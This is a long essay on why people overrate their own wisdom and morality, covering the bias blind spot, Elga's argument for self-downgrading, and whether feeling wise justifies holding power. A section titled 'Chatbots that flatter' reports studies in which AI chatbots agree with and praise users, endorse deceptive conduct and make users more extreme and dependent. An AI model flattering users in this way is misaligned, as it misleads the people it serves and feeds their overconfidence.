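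Gebauer and colleagues attribute this to what they call self-centrality. People who practise a skill come to see it as central to who they are, and they tend to overrate themselves on whatever is important to them. Someone who practises letting go of the ego may therefore become proud of being good at it.

In *Mind-Body Practices and Self-Enhancement*, Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues (2021) repeated both experiments with 97 yoga students and 300 university students in Canada and concluded that their results supported the original finding. FORRT's *Mind-Body Practices and the Self*, an entry in a register of replications, records the outcome as "mixed". The finding therefore held up when other researchers tested it, though perhaps not in every detail.

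This finding may not apply to every form of meditation. Lumma, Heidenreich and Michalak (2020) point out in *How Would the Buddha Rate on Rosenberg's Self-Esteem Scale?* that the meditators practised loving-kindness meditation, which involves wishing oneself and others well. Beginning with goodwill towards oneself might raise self-ratings more than watching one's thoughts does.

Short exercises in paying attention don't seem to reduce bias either. An earlier study reported that a brief online course in mindfulness, meaning actively noticing new things, greatly improved people's performance on tests of bias. Thiedmann, Dejardin and colleagues ran two studies with considerably larger samples and found no such improvement (*Brief Online Socio-Cognitive Mindfulness Interventions Neither Improve Socio-Cognitive Mindfulness nor Cognitive Biases*, 2025).

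### Years of thinking about ethics

These exercises are all short compared with a career spent studying ethics. If moral reflection makes people better, professors of ethics should behave better than their colleagues. Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust tested this in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), a survey of 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other subjects. They asked about eight matters, including voting, giving to charity, keeping in touch with one's mother and answering students' emails, and checked some of the answers against the professors' actual behavior.

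The ethicists did not behave clearly better than both of the other groups on any of the eight issues. They had stricter opinions on some of them, especially eating meat. Sixty percent of the ethicists thought it was morally bad to regularly eat the meat of mammals, compared with 45 percent of the other philosophers and 19 percent of the professors in other subjects. But 37 percent of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33 percent of the other philosophers and 45 percent of the professors in other subjects.

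Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey in 2019 with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. They also found that ethicists behaved no better on most matters. The exception was eating meat, which the ethicists in their sample disapproved of more and reported doing less.

These surveys compare different people at one time, so they can't show whether studying ethics changed anyone's behavior. Perhaps some people are drawn to ethics because they find it hard to be good, and would behave worse if they had chosen another field. Still, a career spent thinking about right and wrong does not seem to give ethicists a good reason to believe they behave better than their colleagues.

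### Confidence without reliability

The philosopher Hilary Kornblith argues in *On Reflection* (2012) that philosophers have expected too much of reflection. People often reflect because they worry that their first opinion may be wrong. But when they reflect, they use the same fallible mind to form a second opinion about whether the first was sound. If the first opinion needed checking, so does the second, and there is no obvious place to stop. People who reflect also usually find reasons for what they already believe, so they can become more confident without becoming more reliable.

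Suppose that 60 percent of Helen's judgements of job applicants are right. When she thinks them over, she approves 90 percent of the right ones, but also 80 percent of the wrong ones because she can't see what is wrong with them. The chance that a judgement she has approved is right is

(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 63 percent.

Thinking it over has raised the chance that Helen's judgement is right by only three percentage points, though she may feel far surer than before. If she approved only 30 percent of wrong judgements, the chance would rise to 82 percent. How much a check helps depends on how much more often she approves right judgements than wrong ones, and her effort isn't part of the formula.

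Unjustified confidence may also do harm. Pronin's chapter cites a study by Uhlmann and Cohen in which people who were especially sure of their own objectivity were especially likely to discriminate against women applying to be chief of police. This correlation doesn't show that confidence caused the discrimination.

The best reply to Kornblith is that there are different kinds of reflection, and some catch more errors than they create. Such a check helps even if it is fallible and has not itself been checked. Sedikides and colleagues describe earlier research in which people who had to explain how an event might turn out in two different ways became less inclined to overestimate the chance of either. People also had to reflect on experimental results to discover that introspection misses bias, and the students who read about those experiments stopped claiming to be less biased than their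 classmates.

A weaker version of Kornblith's argument withstands this reply. He can accept that some kinds of reflection work while denying that reflection deserves trust just because it is reflection. Someone who concludes after long thought that they are wise still needs to show that their way of thinking would have led to a different answer if they were not.

### Seeing one's own decisions as someone else's

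Changing how people look at their decisions can improve self-reflection. In *People see more of their biases in algorithms*, Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge (2024) asked people to rate Uber drivers or Airbnb listings. Each description included useful details, such as a star rating, and an irrelevant one, such as a photograph that showed the driver's age and sex or a name that suggested the host's race. Participants then saw a summary of either their own ratings or those of an algorithm trained on their ratings, and judged how much the irrelevant detail had affected the ratings they saw.

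Across nine experiments, people saw more bias in an algorithm's ratings than in their own. They did so even when the ratings they were told came from an algorithm were actually their own. The result also held when they could earn money by matching the judgement of another person who had seen the same ratings, so they probably weren't just saying what sounded good.

Participants thought star ratings had influenced the algorithm and themselves about equally, and they saw as much bias in an algorithm trained on their own decisions as in other people's decisions, so they weren't simply harsher on algorithms. Carey Morewedge's explanation, in Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows*, is that people have to judge an algorithm by its decisions, as they would another person. It is also less threatening to find a fault in an algorithm than in oneself.

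In the last experiment, participants could correct their own ratings. They corrected more when they believed that an algorithm had made the ratings, and the corrected ratings were less biased. This is stronger evidence than most of the other studies provide, because the researchers measured people's decisions as well as what people said about them. But the experiment depended partly on deception, and people who know the trick may find it harder to see their decisions as an algorithm's.

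### Chatbots that flatter

Other recent experiments show that outside help can make the error worse. Many AI chatbots tend to agree with their users and praise them. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Steve Rathje and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 3,285 people discussed political topics with different chatbots. Short conversations with a flattering chatbot made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, while conversations with one that challenged them had the opposite effect.

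People who had talked to a flattering chatbot also rated themselves further above average on desirable traits such as intelligence and empathy. They enjoyed these conversations more and considered the flattering chatbots unbiased, but considered chatbots that disagreed with them highly biased. We would expect this from naive realism, since people who assume they see things as they are will think a chatbot that agrees with them does too.

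Myra Cheng and colleagues found a similar effect on moral judgements in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2025). The 11 AI models they tested endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than human advisers did, even when the users described manipulating or deceiving someone. In two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives, those who received flattering answers became more convinced that they had been in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering answers as better and were more willing to use the chatbot again.

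A user who describes a quarrel to a chatbot usually gives only one side of it. If the chatbot accepts that account and adds arguments for it, the user gains no new evidence about what happened. Rathje and colleagues found that a one-sided presentation of facts made people more extreme and certain, while praise mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. A chatbot that gave accurate facts without flattery could still mislead people if it chose only the facts that suited them.

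### What a useful check needs

In the algorithm experiments, summaries of ratings showed people what they had done without the reasons they had given themselves for doing it. The flattering chatbots in the other experiments did the opposite, giving people more reasons and leaving out most of what might have counted against them.

By the formula used in Helen's case, approval from a chatbot that approves 95 percent of good decisions and 95 percent of bad ones is no evidence that a decision is good. Constant criticism is no more informative, because a chatbot that objected to every opinion would make people less certain of their correct opinions as well as their mistaken ones. Similarly, a harsh judge may lead the writer of an excellent essay to lower their rating of it as much as the writer of a poor one does. People who want to know how good they are need a critic whose verdict depends on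 the quality of their work.

Other people can sometimes provide a check on self-judgment because they see what a person does, not what the person meant to do. According to Pronin's chapter, students predicted when others would finish a piece of work more accurately than they predicted their own finishing times, and roommates predicted how long the students' romantic relationships would last better than the students did. But friends can flatter, and someone who chooses advisers by how fair they seem is likely to choose people who agree with them.

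Some methods work without anyone having to notice their own bias. Orchestras hold auditions behind a curtain, and some teachers mark papers without seeing the names. Helen could ask a colleague to remove university names from job applications before she reads them. She then could not favour applicants for having attended her own university, even if she was still convinced that she had never done so.

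## How far should you lower your opinion of yourself?

Removing university names from job applications would make Helen's decisions fairer, but she would still not know what to think of her own judgement. If she learns that most people overrate themselves, she has some reason to believe she does too. Philosophers disagree about how strong this reason is and whether it applies to everyone.

### Elga's argument

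The philosopher Adam Elga (2003), in *On overrating oneself... and knowing it*, which appeared in print in 2005, starts with a friend he calls Daria, who believes in astrology. He shows her studies that count against it. She agrees that they are strong evidence and that she has nothing comparable on the other side, but she goes on believing in astrology as firmly as before because it makes her happy. Elga thinks she is breaking a basic rule of reasoning, and that most people break the same rule when they rate themselves. His argument runs as follows:

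1. Most people rate themselves more highly than they should.
2. You have no good reason to think you are an exception.
3. So your evidence supports a lower opinion of yourself than the one you have.
4. You should not hold a belief that goes against what you reasonably think your evidence supports.
5. So you should lower your opinion of yourself.

Elga accepted this conclusion but found that it made no difference to him. He could tell himself in his office that he was not as good as he had thought, but the idea stopped influencing him as soon as he had to make dinner or write a paper. He doubts that other biases would be so hard to correct. If he learned that people overestimate how long they spend in lifts, he would lower his own estimate without trying. Experiments have also found that people who read about the better-than-average effect mostly stand by their self-ratings.

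Elga defends the second step against the objection that the findings are only statistical and show nothing about any one person. He gives the example of a pilot who learns during a flight that altimeters, which measure height, tend to read too high. The pilot doesn't know whether his own altimeter is wrong, but he should still assume he is lower than it shows.

Elga agrees that the effect arises partly because people rate themselves by their own standards, as Ruth, Omar and Lena do. But this can't explain why people expect to recover from illnesses faster than they do, because recovery time doesn't depend on a personal standard. Researchers have found the effect in managers and professors as well as students, so it doesn't help to say that the studies tested other kinds of people. Elga suspects that philosophers are especially prone to the effect, because people tend to think they have formed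 their views more objectively than their peers.

A high opinion of oneself may also be useful. Elga cites evidence that it is associated with happiness and persistence, and weaker evidence that depressed people see themselves more accurately. These findings are reasons to want a high opinion of oneself, but they are not evidence that it is accurate, and Daria could defend astrology in the same way.

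Elga admits at the end that he "waffles" between two opinions of himself. He holds the lower one when he thinks about the research and the higher one the rest of the time. He considers this better than what Daria does, because he corrects himself whenever he notices the conflict. For example, a lecturer who thinks his lecture is going very well would admit, if reminded of the research, that it was probably going less well.

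This is a weak defence because people rely on their opinion of themselves mostly when they are busy, for example when deciding whether to take advice or check their work. A correction they make only while thinking about psychology will not improve those decisions.

### Evidence about one's own judgement

The research on self-ratings is higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how reliable one's judgement is rather than about the matter being judged. Suppose a doctor works out a dose and then realises she has been awake for thirty hours. She should be less sure of the dose because tired doctors make mistakes, even though her tiredness has nothing to do with the patient's weight or the strength of the drug.

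Kornblith's argument about reflection implies that someone who doubts a calculation she did while tired can't settle the matter by redoing it while still tired, so she needs a calculator or a colleague. Similarly, people who learn that most of us overrate our honesty can't show that they are exceptions by remembering how honest they have been, because they would remember the same examples if their memory were biased.

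The right response also depends on how a judgement goes wrong. Egan and Elga (2005), in *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, distinguish between unreliable faculties, which don't track the truth well, and anti-reliable ones, which tend to be wrong. A traveller should ignore a compass whose needle spins at random, but can use one that always points south to find north.

Self-ratings are too high on average, but they rise a little with ability, so people should lower a high opinion of themselves rather than ignore or reverse it. Similarly, if altimeters read 300 metres too high on average, a pilot whose altimeter shows 2,000 metres should assume he is at about 1,700.

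Self-ratings need a second correction because they correlate so weakly with ability. Most people who have no better evidence should move their self-rating most of the way towards average.

There is also a limit to how mistaken people can reasonably think they are about a given subject, as Egan and Elga prove. For example, if a woman thinks that 70 of her 100 answers to yes-or-no questions are wrong, she can reverse them all and expect to get 70 right. She can't reasonably keep her answers and still believe that most of them are wrong.

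### Can most people reasonably think they are above average?

Elga's first step requires people to have made a real error. The three kinds of drivers in the earlier example had made none, and *Apparent Overconfidence* (Benoît and Dubra, 2011) makes the same argument. A simpler version with two kinds of drivers shows what this means for an individual.

Suppose that half of all drivers are good and never crash. The other half are bad and have a 40 percent chance of crashing in their first year. Nobody knows at the start which kind they are. After a year, 50 good drivers and 30 bad ones in every 100 have a clean record. For each of these 80 drivers, the chance of being good is

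0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 62.5 percent.

The 20 drivers who crashed know that they are bad. The other 80 percent of drivers correctly conclude that they are probably in the better half, with a 62.5 percent chance each. The beliefs of all 100 drivers are also right on average, since 0.8 × 62.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 50 percent.

If a driver with a clean record learns that 80 percent of drivers rate themselves as he rates himself, he has no reason to change his mind, because he should have expected that figure. But if the 80 percent had each claimed a 75 percent chance of being good, the average across all drivers would be at least 60 percent, and drivers as a group would be overconfident by at least ten points. Even then, he could not tell from the figures which drivers were overconfident.

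Two people can each reasonably think they are better than the other. *Self-Evaluation* (Brian, 2004), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, makes this point in reply to Elga, using American football teams as an example. Weaker teams get earlier draft picks, the turns in which teams choose new players. If two teams each expect to be better than the other, both should therefore be happy to swap picks.

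Suppose two drivers with clean records meet, and neither knows the other's record. Each gives himself a 62.5 percent chance of being a good driver and the other a 50 percent chance. Their disagreement is reasonable because each knows something the other doesn't. Once they compare records, both should give each driver a 62.5 percent chance, and neither has a reason to think himself better.

To find real errors, researchers need to know how sure people are and how well they then do. Benoît and colleagues measured both in experiments with bets. In the first, 74 percent of participants chose to bet on finishing in the top half of a quiz rather than on a draw with even odds. This could be as reasonable as the drivers' beliefs. Some of these people were not very sure of themselves either, since 22 percent of them switched to the draw when it offered a 60 percent chance of winning.

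The second experiment gave clearer evidence of error. 35 percent of the students gave themselves at least an 80 percent chance of finishing in the top half, but only 58 percent of those students did. If they had judged their chances correctly, a result that low would have had less than a 1 percent chance. Benoît and colleagues also mention four other experiments that they consider proper tests, and two of the four found that people overrated their rank. Elga's first step therefore has some good evidence behind it, but much less than you would expect from the number of surveys.

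### Being reasonable and still being wrong

People who are too sure of themselves may not have reasoned badly. *Being Rational and Being Wrong* (Dorst 2023) examines studies of calibration, which compare how sure people are with how often they are right. If someone is well calibrated, 80 percent of the statements they are 80 percent sure of will be true.

Dorst recruited 200 Americans and asked them which of two American cities had more people. On average they were 80 percent sure of their answers but got 68 percent right. On the harder questions, which more than a quarter of people got wrong, they were 75 percent sure and only 45 percent right. On the easier ones they were 85 percent sure and 92 percent right, so they were underconfident.

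Dorst argues that even perfectly rational people would show some of this pattern, which psychologists often treat as a sign of irrationality. He imagines a woman called Bianca who can tell exactly how likely each of a set of biased coins is to land heads, so over many tosses her confidence is perfectly calibrated. But in the rounds of Dorst's simulation where only 60 percent of her guesses came true, her confidence averaged 72.7 percent. In the rounds where 90 percent came true, it averaged 77 percent. She looks overconfident in the first case and underconfident in the second only because she couldn't foresee her luck.

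The people in Dorst's study made larger errors than Bianca. His simulations came close to their results only after he added random errors of judgement or misleading information, such as an outdated geography textbook might give a student. He thought to apply the misleading-information explanation after he had seen the data, which makes its good fit less convincing. Some apparent overconfidence is probably what rational people would show, but his study can't establish how much.

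Dorst's defence also leaves Elga's conclusion largely intact. People who learn that they have been overconfident should lower their confidence, even if their overconfidence was reasonable. Similarly, a student who learns that her textbook is out of date has done nothing wrong, but she should become less sure of what it taught her. Dorst himself considers calibration a good guide to how wrong people's past judgements were and how they could do better.

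People who misjudge their own ability may not find out from experience. *Rationally Misplaced Confidence* (Lemoine, 2018) presents a mathematical model of people who learn about their ability and try harder when they feel confident. If they believe effort reliably improves results, they lose overconfidence faster than underconfidence and end up underrating themselves on average. If they believe effort exposes them more to chance, they end up overrating themselves. In both cases their errors last a long time even though they learn rationally.

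### The case against blanket modesty

If everyone should be more modest, the simplest rule would be to assume that you are no better than average. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, attacks such rules in his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). According to *Book review* (2017), on the blog Bayesian Investor, the book argues against people's reluctance to believe they know better than the average person.

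Yudkowsky objects that such a rule makes people throw away evidence. They have to place themselves in a very broad group, such as everyone who thinks their own reasoning is good, and assume that they are as reliable as the group's average member. He compares this with dreaming. If people were dreaming a third of the time when they believed they were awake, the same rule would require someone eating lunch in a noisy café to accept a one in three chance that they were asleep. But that person has plenty of evidence that they are awake, and they can use it even though dreamers can't.

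He also argues that modest people make exceptions. Most people believe in a god, but atheists who recommend modesty don't usually change their minds about religion because of this. They trust their own reasoning about religion, so they need to explain why others shouldn't trust theirs on other questions.

Yudkowsky thinks people should defer to others when they have specific evidence for doing so. He describes spending about two months writing a lesson about sunk costs (costs that people have already paid and can't recover), although his colleague Anna Salamon had advised him to find volunteers and improvise. The lesson failed, and he became more hesitant to disagree with her, though not with people in general.

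Benoît and colleagues' second experiment shows how much specific evidence can matter. The students took a five-question practice quiz, then estimated their chance of finishing in the top half on the full quiz. The table leaves out seven students who got fewer than three questions right.

| Practice score | Students | Average estimate of their chance | Share who finished in the top half |
|---|---|---|---|
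| 3 | 14 | 68% | 36% |
| 4 | 22 | 69% | 41% |
| 5 | 31 | 71% | 71% |

On average, the students overestimated their chances by 17 points. If every student had subtracted 17 points, the accurate estimates of those who got five right would have become 17 points too low, while the estimates of those who got three right would still have been 15 points too high. The groups are small, but a practice score was a better guide than subtracting the same amount from everyone's estimate.

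### Judging one's own exemption

Some people are above average, and Yudkowsky is right that they don't need to ignore good evidence of it. But people have to judge whether their evidence is good, and the same bias can affect that judgement. Someone who overrates her reasoning will probably overrate her reasons for thinking she is an exception.

We can test such a reason by asking how much more common it is among people who really are above average. Suppose that 70 percent of the better half of judges, and 60 percent of the worse half, have read about biases and believe that they correct for them. For a person who has done so, the chance of being in the better half is

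0.7 / (0.7 + 0.6) = 54 percent.

Now suppose that 70 percent of the better half, but only 20 percent of the worse half, have a good record in a forecasting contest scored by someone else. Someone with such a record has a 78 percent chance of being in the better half. Of the two people, only the one with the forecasting record has a strong reason to exempt themselves, though both may feel that they do.

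Research on the bias blind spot suggests that feeling unusually objective is a reason of the first kind, because people who claimed to be less biased than others generally were not. A record of results is better evidence, but only if people count their failures too. Someone who decides after a contest that the questions she got wrong were unfair is again relying on her own judgment that she is an exception. She could avoid this by deciding beforehand which results will count.

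*In defence of epistemic modesty*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests keeping two estimates of how likely a claim is. A person might think a claim 80 percent likely on her own judgment alone, but 60 percent likely once she allows for the views of people who judge as well as she does. The first estimate is often more useful to others, who can combine it with their own without counting the same opinions twice, but she should act on the second. People could do the same when rating themselves, and so admit that they feel well above average without relying on that feeling.

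### Are your opponents more biased than you?

People often avoid lowering their opinion of themselves by finding fault with those who disagree with them. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and disagreement*, argues that if you consider someone as good a judge as you are, you should give their conclusions the same weight as your own. Suppose Helen thinks Paul judges job applicants as well as she does. They disagree about ten applicants, and each time she assumes that Paul made the mistake. She would then conclude that she is the better judge, though nobody has checked any of the decisions. Elga considers it absurd to think that this conclusion could be reasonable.

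Helen might reply that Paul is biased. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, calls this "debunking" and asks how often it can make it rational to keep a disputed belief. Even if Paul is biased, Helen needs a reason to think that she is less biased than he is, and the bias blind spot makes her own impression of this unreliable.

In *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022), the philosopher Thomas Kelly gives a reason why people may be rationally committed to thinking their opponents biased. Suppose Helen thinks that a series of jobs should each pay about £40,000, and Paul always suggests £50,000. If she is right, he consistently errs in one direction, which is a bias. She can conclude this without knowing how he reached his figures. Some of the blind spot may therefore come from ordinary disagreement rather than vanity.

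But Paul can use the same reasoning to conclude that Helen is biased towards low salaries. She believes he is biased because she believes she is right about the salary, so she can't use his bias to defend her view of the salary. She needs evidence of his bias that would count even if she were wrong about the salary, such as the fact that Paul's brother has applied for one of the jobs. She should then look just as hard for such evidence about herself. If the salaries come out of her own department's budget, she has a reason to distrust her own judgment as well as Paul's.

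## Does believing yourself wise and benevolent make you fit to rule?

Helen can ask a colleague to check her view of a salary, and her department's budget limits the damage if she is wrong. A ruler with great power can ignore colleagues and make millions of people live with a mistake. Someone who thinks they should have such power might reason like this:

1. I am wiser and more moral than most people.
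2. My idea of what is good is right.
3. Power will not change me.
4. So I should rule.

Each of the first three claims could be false, so it is less likely that all three are true than that any one of them is. If the claims are unrelated, someone who is 80 percent sure of each should be only 51 percent sure of all three (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). They would still need a further reason to think that being wise and good gives anyone a right to rule.

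### Wisdom, goodness and the right standard

Being wiser than most people does little to qualify someone to rule, since nearly half of all adults meet that standard. Governing also takes particular skills, such as choosing honest advisers and noticing when a policy has failed, which a thoughtful and kind person may lack. And since most people rate their own morality too favourably, feeling morally superior is weak evidence of being more moral than even the median person.

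People who rank highest by their own moral code may still have the wrong code, and a mistaken code does more harm in a ruler than in a private citizen. If Ruth puts too much weight on honesty, her friends may find her tactless, but if she governed a country, she could make white lies a crime. Being steadfast can make a mistaken code more dangerous. Refugees have sometimes survived because a border guard took a bribe, when a guard who believed in his orders would have turned them back.

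In a 1793 essay on theory and practice, the philosopher Immanuel Kant wrote that a well-meaning government that cares for its subjects as a father cares for his children is the greatest despotism imaginable. He objected that it treats adults as unable to judge what will make them happy. A ruler could wrong people in this way even when right about what would make them happy.

### What the belief is worth as evidence

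How much does it tell us that someone believes they would rule well? Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person in ten would. Of these people, 90 percent believe they would rule well, but so do 80 percent of everyone else. In a group of 1,000 people, 100 would rule well and 90 of them believe it. The other 900 would not, and 720 of them believe they would. The chance that a believer is right is therefore

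90 / (90 + 720) = 11 percent.

Before we knew what the person believed, the chance that they would rule well was 10 percent. Learning that they believe themselves wise and benevolent raises it only to 11 percent, because the belief is nearly as common among people who would rule badly.

Better evidence would be much more common among people who would rule well than among people who wouldn't. To raise the chance that someone would rule well from 10 to 50 percent, it would have to be nine times as common. The table gives more invented examples.

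| Evidence | Share of those who would rule well | Share of the rest | Chance of ruling well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes they would rule well | 90% | 80% | 11% |
| Has the praise of friends they chose | 80% | 60% | 13% |
| Has a good record in a smaller office, according to independent auditors | 60% | 15% | 31% |
| Has that record, and once gave up a post on time after losing a vote | 36% | 3% | 57% |

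The last two rows describe tests that people can fail, with results that others can check. But even a person with both kinds of evidence has a 43 percent chance of ruling badly in this example.

The chance is lower still if people who would rule badly are more likely to seek power. If they are twice as likely to seek it as people who would rule well, only about 6 percent of the power-seekers who believe themselves wise and benevolent would rule well.

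### Giving people real power

If dishonest people are especially keen to hold office, a corrupt minister may have been dishonest all along, so it is hard to tell from watching ministers whether power changes people. *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) avoided this problem by assigning power at random.

Their first experiment involved 478 business students in Switzerland, 162 of whom became leaders. Each leader had either one or three followers and made one anonymous decision about real money. By default, the leader received 220 points and each follower 190. The leader could instead give up 10 points so that each follower got 20 more, or take 50 extra points, which cost the followers 60 in total. Some leaders could also take 150 extra points, which cost the followers 180.

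*Does power corrupt the mind?* (Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues, 2021) used the same design with 149 leaders at another European university. The table shows how many leaders chose a selfish option. The figures for the first experiment are estimates from a statistical model, and those for the second are simple shares.

| Leader's power | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
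| One follower, three options | 39% | 24% |
| Three followers, three options | 61% | 26% |
| One follower, four options | 59% | 53% |
| Three followers, four options | 78% | 47% |

Leaders with more options made more selfish choices in both experiments, but leaders with more followers did so only in the first. The effect of more options was no longer statistically significant when Giurge and colleagues put back 14 leaders whose sessions had been too small to keep them anonymous. Perhaps leaders behave better when they can tell whom they are hurting.

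Both results could have occurred without a change of character. With three followers, each lost 20 points instead of 60, so the selfish choice may have seemed less harmful. The fourth option offered a bigger prize, and someone who would not exploit others for 50 points may always have been willing to do it for 150.

The second experiment by Bendahan and colleagues comes closer to the would-be ruler's situation, because participants said what a responsible leader should choose before anyone knew who would lead. Only 3 percent picked the selfish option, and the researchers told everyone the result. The 168 leaders in the analysis then made 15 decisions each. All of them started with one follower and three options, but 72 randomly chosen leaders got two more followers after five decisions and a fourth option, the most selfish one, after ten.

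Among leaders who had not endorsed the selfish option beforehand, 50 of the 94 with only one follower (53 percent) broke their own standard by making at least one selfish choice in the last ten decisions. Among those with more power, 54 of 67 (81 percent) did so.

Leaders who had scored higher for honesty on a personality questionnaire several weeks earlier made fewer selfish choices at the start, but the researchers found no sign that honesty protected them from the effect of extra power. An experiment of this size could have missed a modest protective effect. The questionnaire also relied on people's own answers, so some high scorers may only have had a high opinion of their honesty. Power had a stronger effect on leaders with high testosterone, though it also affected those with low testosterone.

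Giurge and colleagues also tested whether power changes how people think about moral questions. After learning how much power they would have, but before dividing the money, leaders considered three dilemmas. In one, a doctor had to decide whether to give an overdose of painkillers to a patient in pain. Leaders with three followers scored an estimated 6.6 points lower (about half a standard deviation) than those with one on a 100-point measure of how much weight they gave to general principles such as justice. If the finding holds up, power could affect how rulers reason even about matters unrelated to their own interests. The evidence that this change in reasoning made leaders more selfish was weak and disappeared in some analyses.

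### People whom power might improve

Some research is more encouraging. In *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012), DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues surveyed working adults and ran a laboratory experiment. They measured moral identity, or how central being moral is to a person's view of themselves. Feeling powerful was linked to more selfish behaviour in people with a weak moral identity, but less in people with a strong one.

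Sturm and Antonakis (2015) suggest in their review *Interpersonal Power* that power frees people to express themselves, so its effects may depend on what they were like before. Power can also make the same behaviour corrupt without any change in character. A builder who finds work for his cousin is being helpful, but if he became a minister, doing the same would be corrupt.

The finding that a moral identity protects people who gain power is hard to reconcile with the finding that honesty did not protect leaders. Both could be right, because the studies measured different traits and gave people different kinds of power. But would-be rulers can't assume that power will improve them. People who say that being moral is central to their identity may still excuse selfish choices of their own that they would condemn in others.

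Feeling entitled to power may make this worse. In one of the five studies in *Power Increases Hypocrisy* (2010), powerful people condemned cheating more than powerless people did but also cheated more. The pattern reversed when people held power illegitimately: they judged themselves more strictly than they judged others. If this is right, someone who thinks their wisdom entitles them to rule may be less strict with themselves than someone who doubts it. The finding needs independent confirmation, especially because Diederik Stapel, a co-author, later admitted to making up data in other studies.

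### How well the power studies have replicated

Most experiments on power don't give anyone real power. Researchers ask some people to write about a time they had power over someone, and others to write about a time someone had power over them. In 2006, the psychologist Adam Galinsky and his colleagues did this with 42 students, who then judged how a reader would take a sarcastic email. Those who had written about having power were more likely to forget that the reader lacked the background to spot the sarcasm. Researchers at about 20 sites later repeated the experiment with 2,969 people. The effect size was 0.77 in the original and 0.03 in the replication.

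In another experiment from the 2006 paper, people drew the letter E on their forehead, to test whether they would draw it so that others could read it. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, found a trend in the expected direction in one sample but not in the others. Their combined result is compatible with no effect, or with a modest effect in either direction.

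Writing about power may not make people feel powerful. In *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?*, the standard methods failed to change people's sense of power in two of three experiments. Adam Galinsky and others have argued that the effects shrink or reverse when people struggle to remember having power, which could explain some of the failures. If they are right, the original findings would also be less useful for predicting how actual rulers behave.

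Summaries of the research disagree too. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 106 results from 14,871 people and found that briefly feeling powerful had no significant overall effect on how helpful people were. *Differentiating the effects of power and status on unethical behavior* (Zhang and Wei, 2024) combined 132 samples and found that having power was associated with more unethical behaviour, and being respected with less. Both could be true, since someone can cheat more without helping less. But *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status* (2025) reports that power can make people more helpful.

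Experiments with real money are more convincing than experiments that rely on memories, but they are few and small, and their leaders were students who controlled modest sums for about an hour. They show that many people who sincerely state a standard will break it when they can profit from it, though not that power corrupts everyone. A sincere promise to stay the same is therefore poor evidence that someone will.

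### Why rulers may judge badly

Power could also make a ruler's decisions worse without making the ruler selfish. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant wrote that we should neither expect nor wish philosophers to become kings, because holding power inevitably corrupts the free judgement of reason. He thought philosophers would be more useful if kings let them speak in public and listened to them.

One danger is that people stop telling the ruler the truth. In the essay *Hansonian Optimism*, Scott Alexander imagines a kind and wise king whom tradition forbids to leave his palace. Everything he knows about his kingdom comes from his viziers, who are in league with cruel nobles. When a woman travels from town to town to speak up for starving peasants, the viziers tell him that she is trying to start a civil war for her own gain, and he has her executed. The king governs very badly with a clear conscience,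 never facing a hard moral choice because the viziers hide anything that might lead him to choose against their wishes.

Alexander meant the king as a picture of the mind, in which a well-meaning conscious self gets its information from selfish motives it can't see, so he takes a generous view of people who do wrong. A reader replied that anyone who has power over other people's lives and chooses to stay uninformed is to blame for the results. That seems right for actual kings. This king could have sent for the woman and listened to her, and if his viziers had refused to fetch her, he would have learned something from that. But examining his own motives would not have helped, just as introspection doesn't reveal influences that work outside awareness.

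### Does knowing better give anyone the right to rule?

Suppose that someone really is wise and good, and that power will not change them. Plato's *Republic*, written in the fourth century BC, contains the best-known argument for letting such people rule. Plato compares a city to a ship whose sailors quarrel over who should steer. None of them has studied navigation, and they dismiss the one trained navigator as a useless stargazer. Plato thought that governing, like navigation, requires knowledge, above all of what is good, and that cities would have no rest from their troubles until philosophers ruled them.

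Plato's philosophers don't appoint themselves, however. Others select them young and test them repeatedly. They study mathematics for ten years and philosophical argument for five, then spend 15 years in lesser offices, and can't rule until they are 50. They own almost nothing, and they would rather be studying. Plato thought the best-governed city was the one whose rulers were least eager to rule. In the *Laws*, which he wrote in old age, he thought even a person who understood the common good would give in to greed if they ruled without answering to anyone.

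In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund breaks the case for rule by the wise into three claims: that some political decisions are better than others, that some people know better than others which those are, and that their knowledge entitles them to rule. He is willing to accept the first two but rejects the third, which he thinks confuses being an expert with being the boss. For example, your doctor may know better than you what you should eat, but that doesn't give her the right to order you to eat it.

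Estlund argues that political power over people needs a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept. Reasonable people disagree about who is wise, so a would-be ruler can't justify power by claiming to be wiser than others, even if the claim is true. He also points out that the best-educated citizens may share biases that nobody has identified, which could cancel out the benefit of their knowledge. A difficulty with his standard is that someone has to decide which points of view are reasonable.

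In *Against Democracy* (2016), Jason Brennan defends a larger role for knowledge in politics. He asks readers to imagine a jury that convicts a defendant without considering the evidence. The defendant has a right not to lose his freedom to such a jury, even if the verdict happens to be correct. Brennan thinks citizens have a similar right not to live under decisions made by ignorant or irrational voters. Among other systems, he considers giving extra votes to people who pass a test of political knowledge, or letting a council of such people veto bad laws.

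Brennan argues that incompetence can take authority away, not that knowledge gives it, so he partly avoids Estlund's objection. In practice, somebody must write the competence test, and a ruling party could write one that its opponents tend to fail. Brennan's view also does little to support a person who feels called to rule. If voters must show that they are competent before they decide for others, so must a ruler, and feeling wise doesn't show competence.

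### When the reasons for taking power seem good

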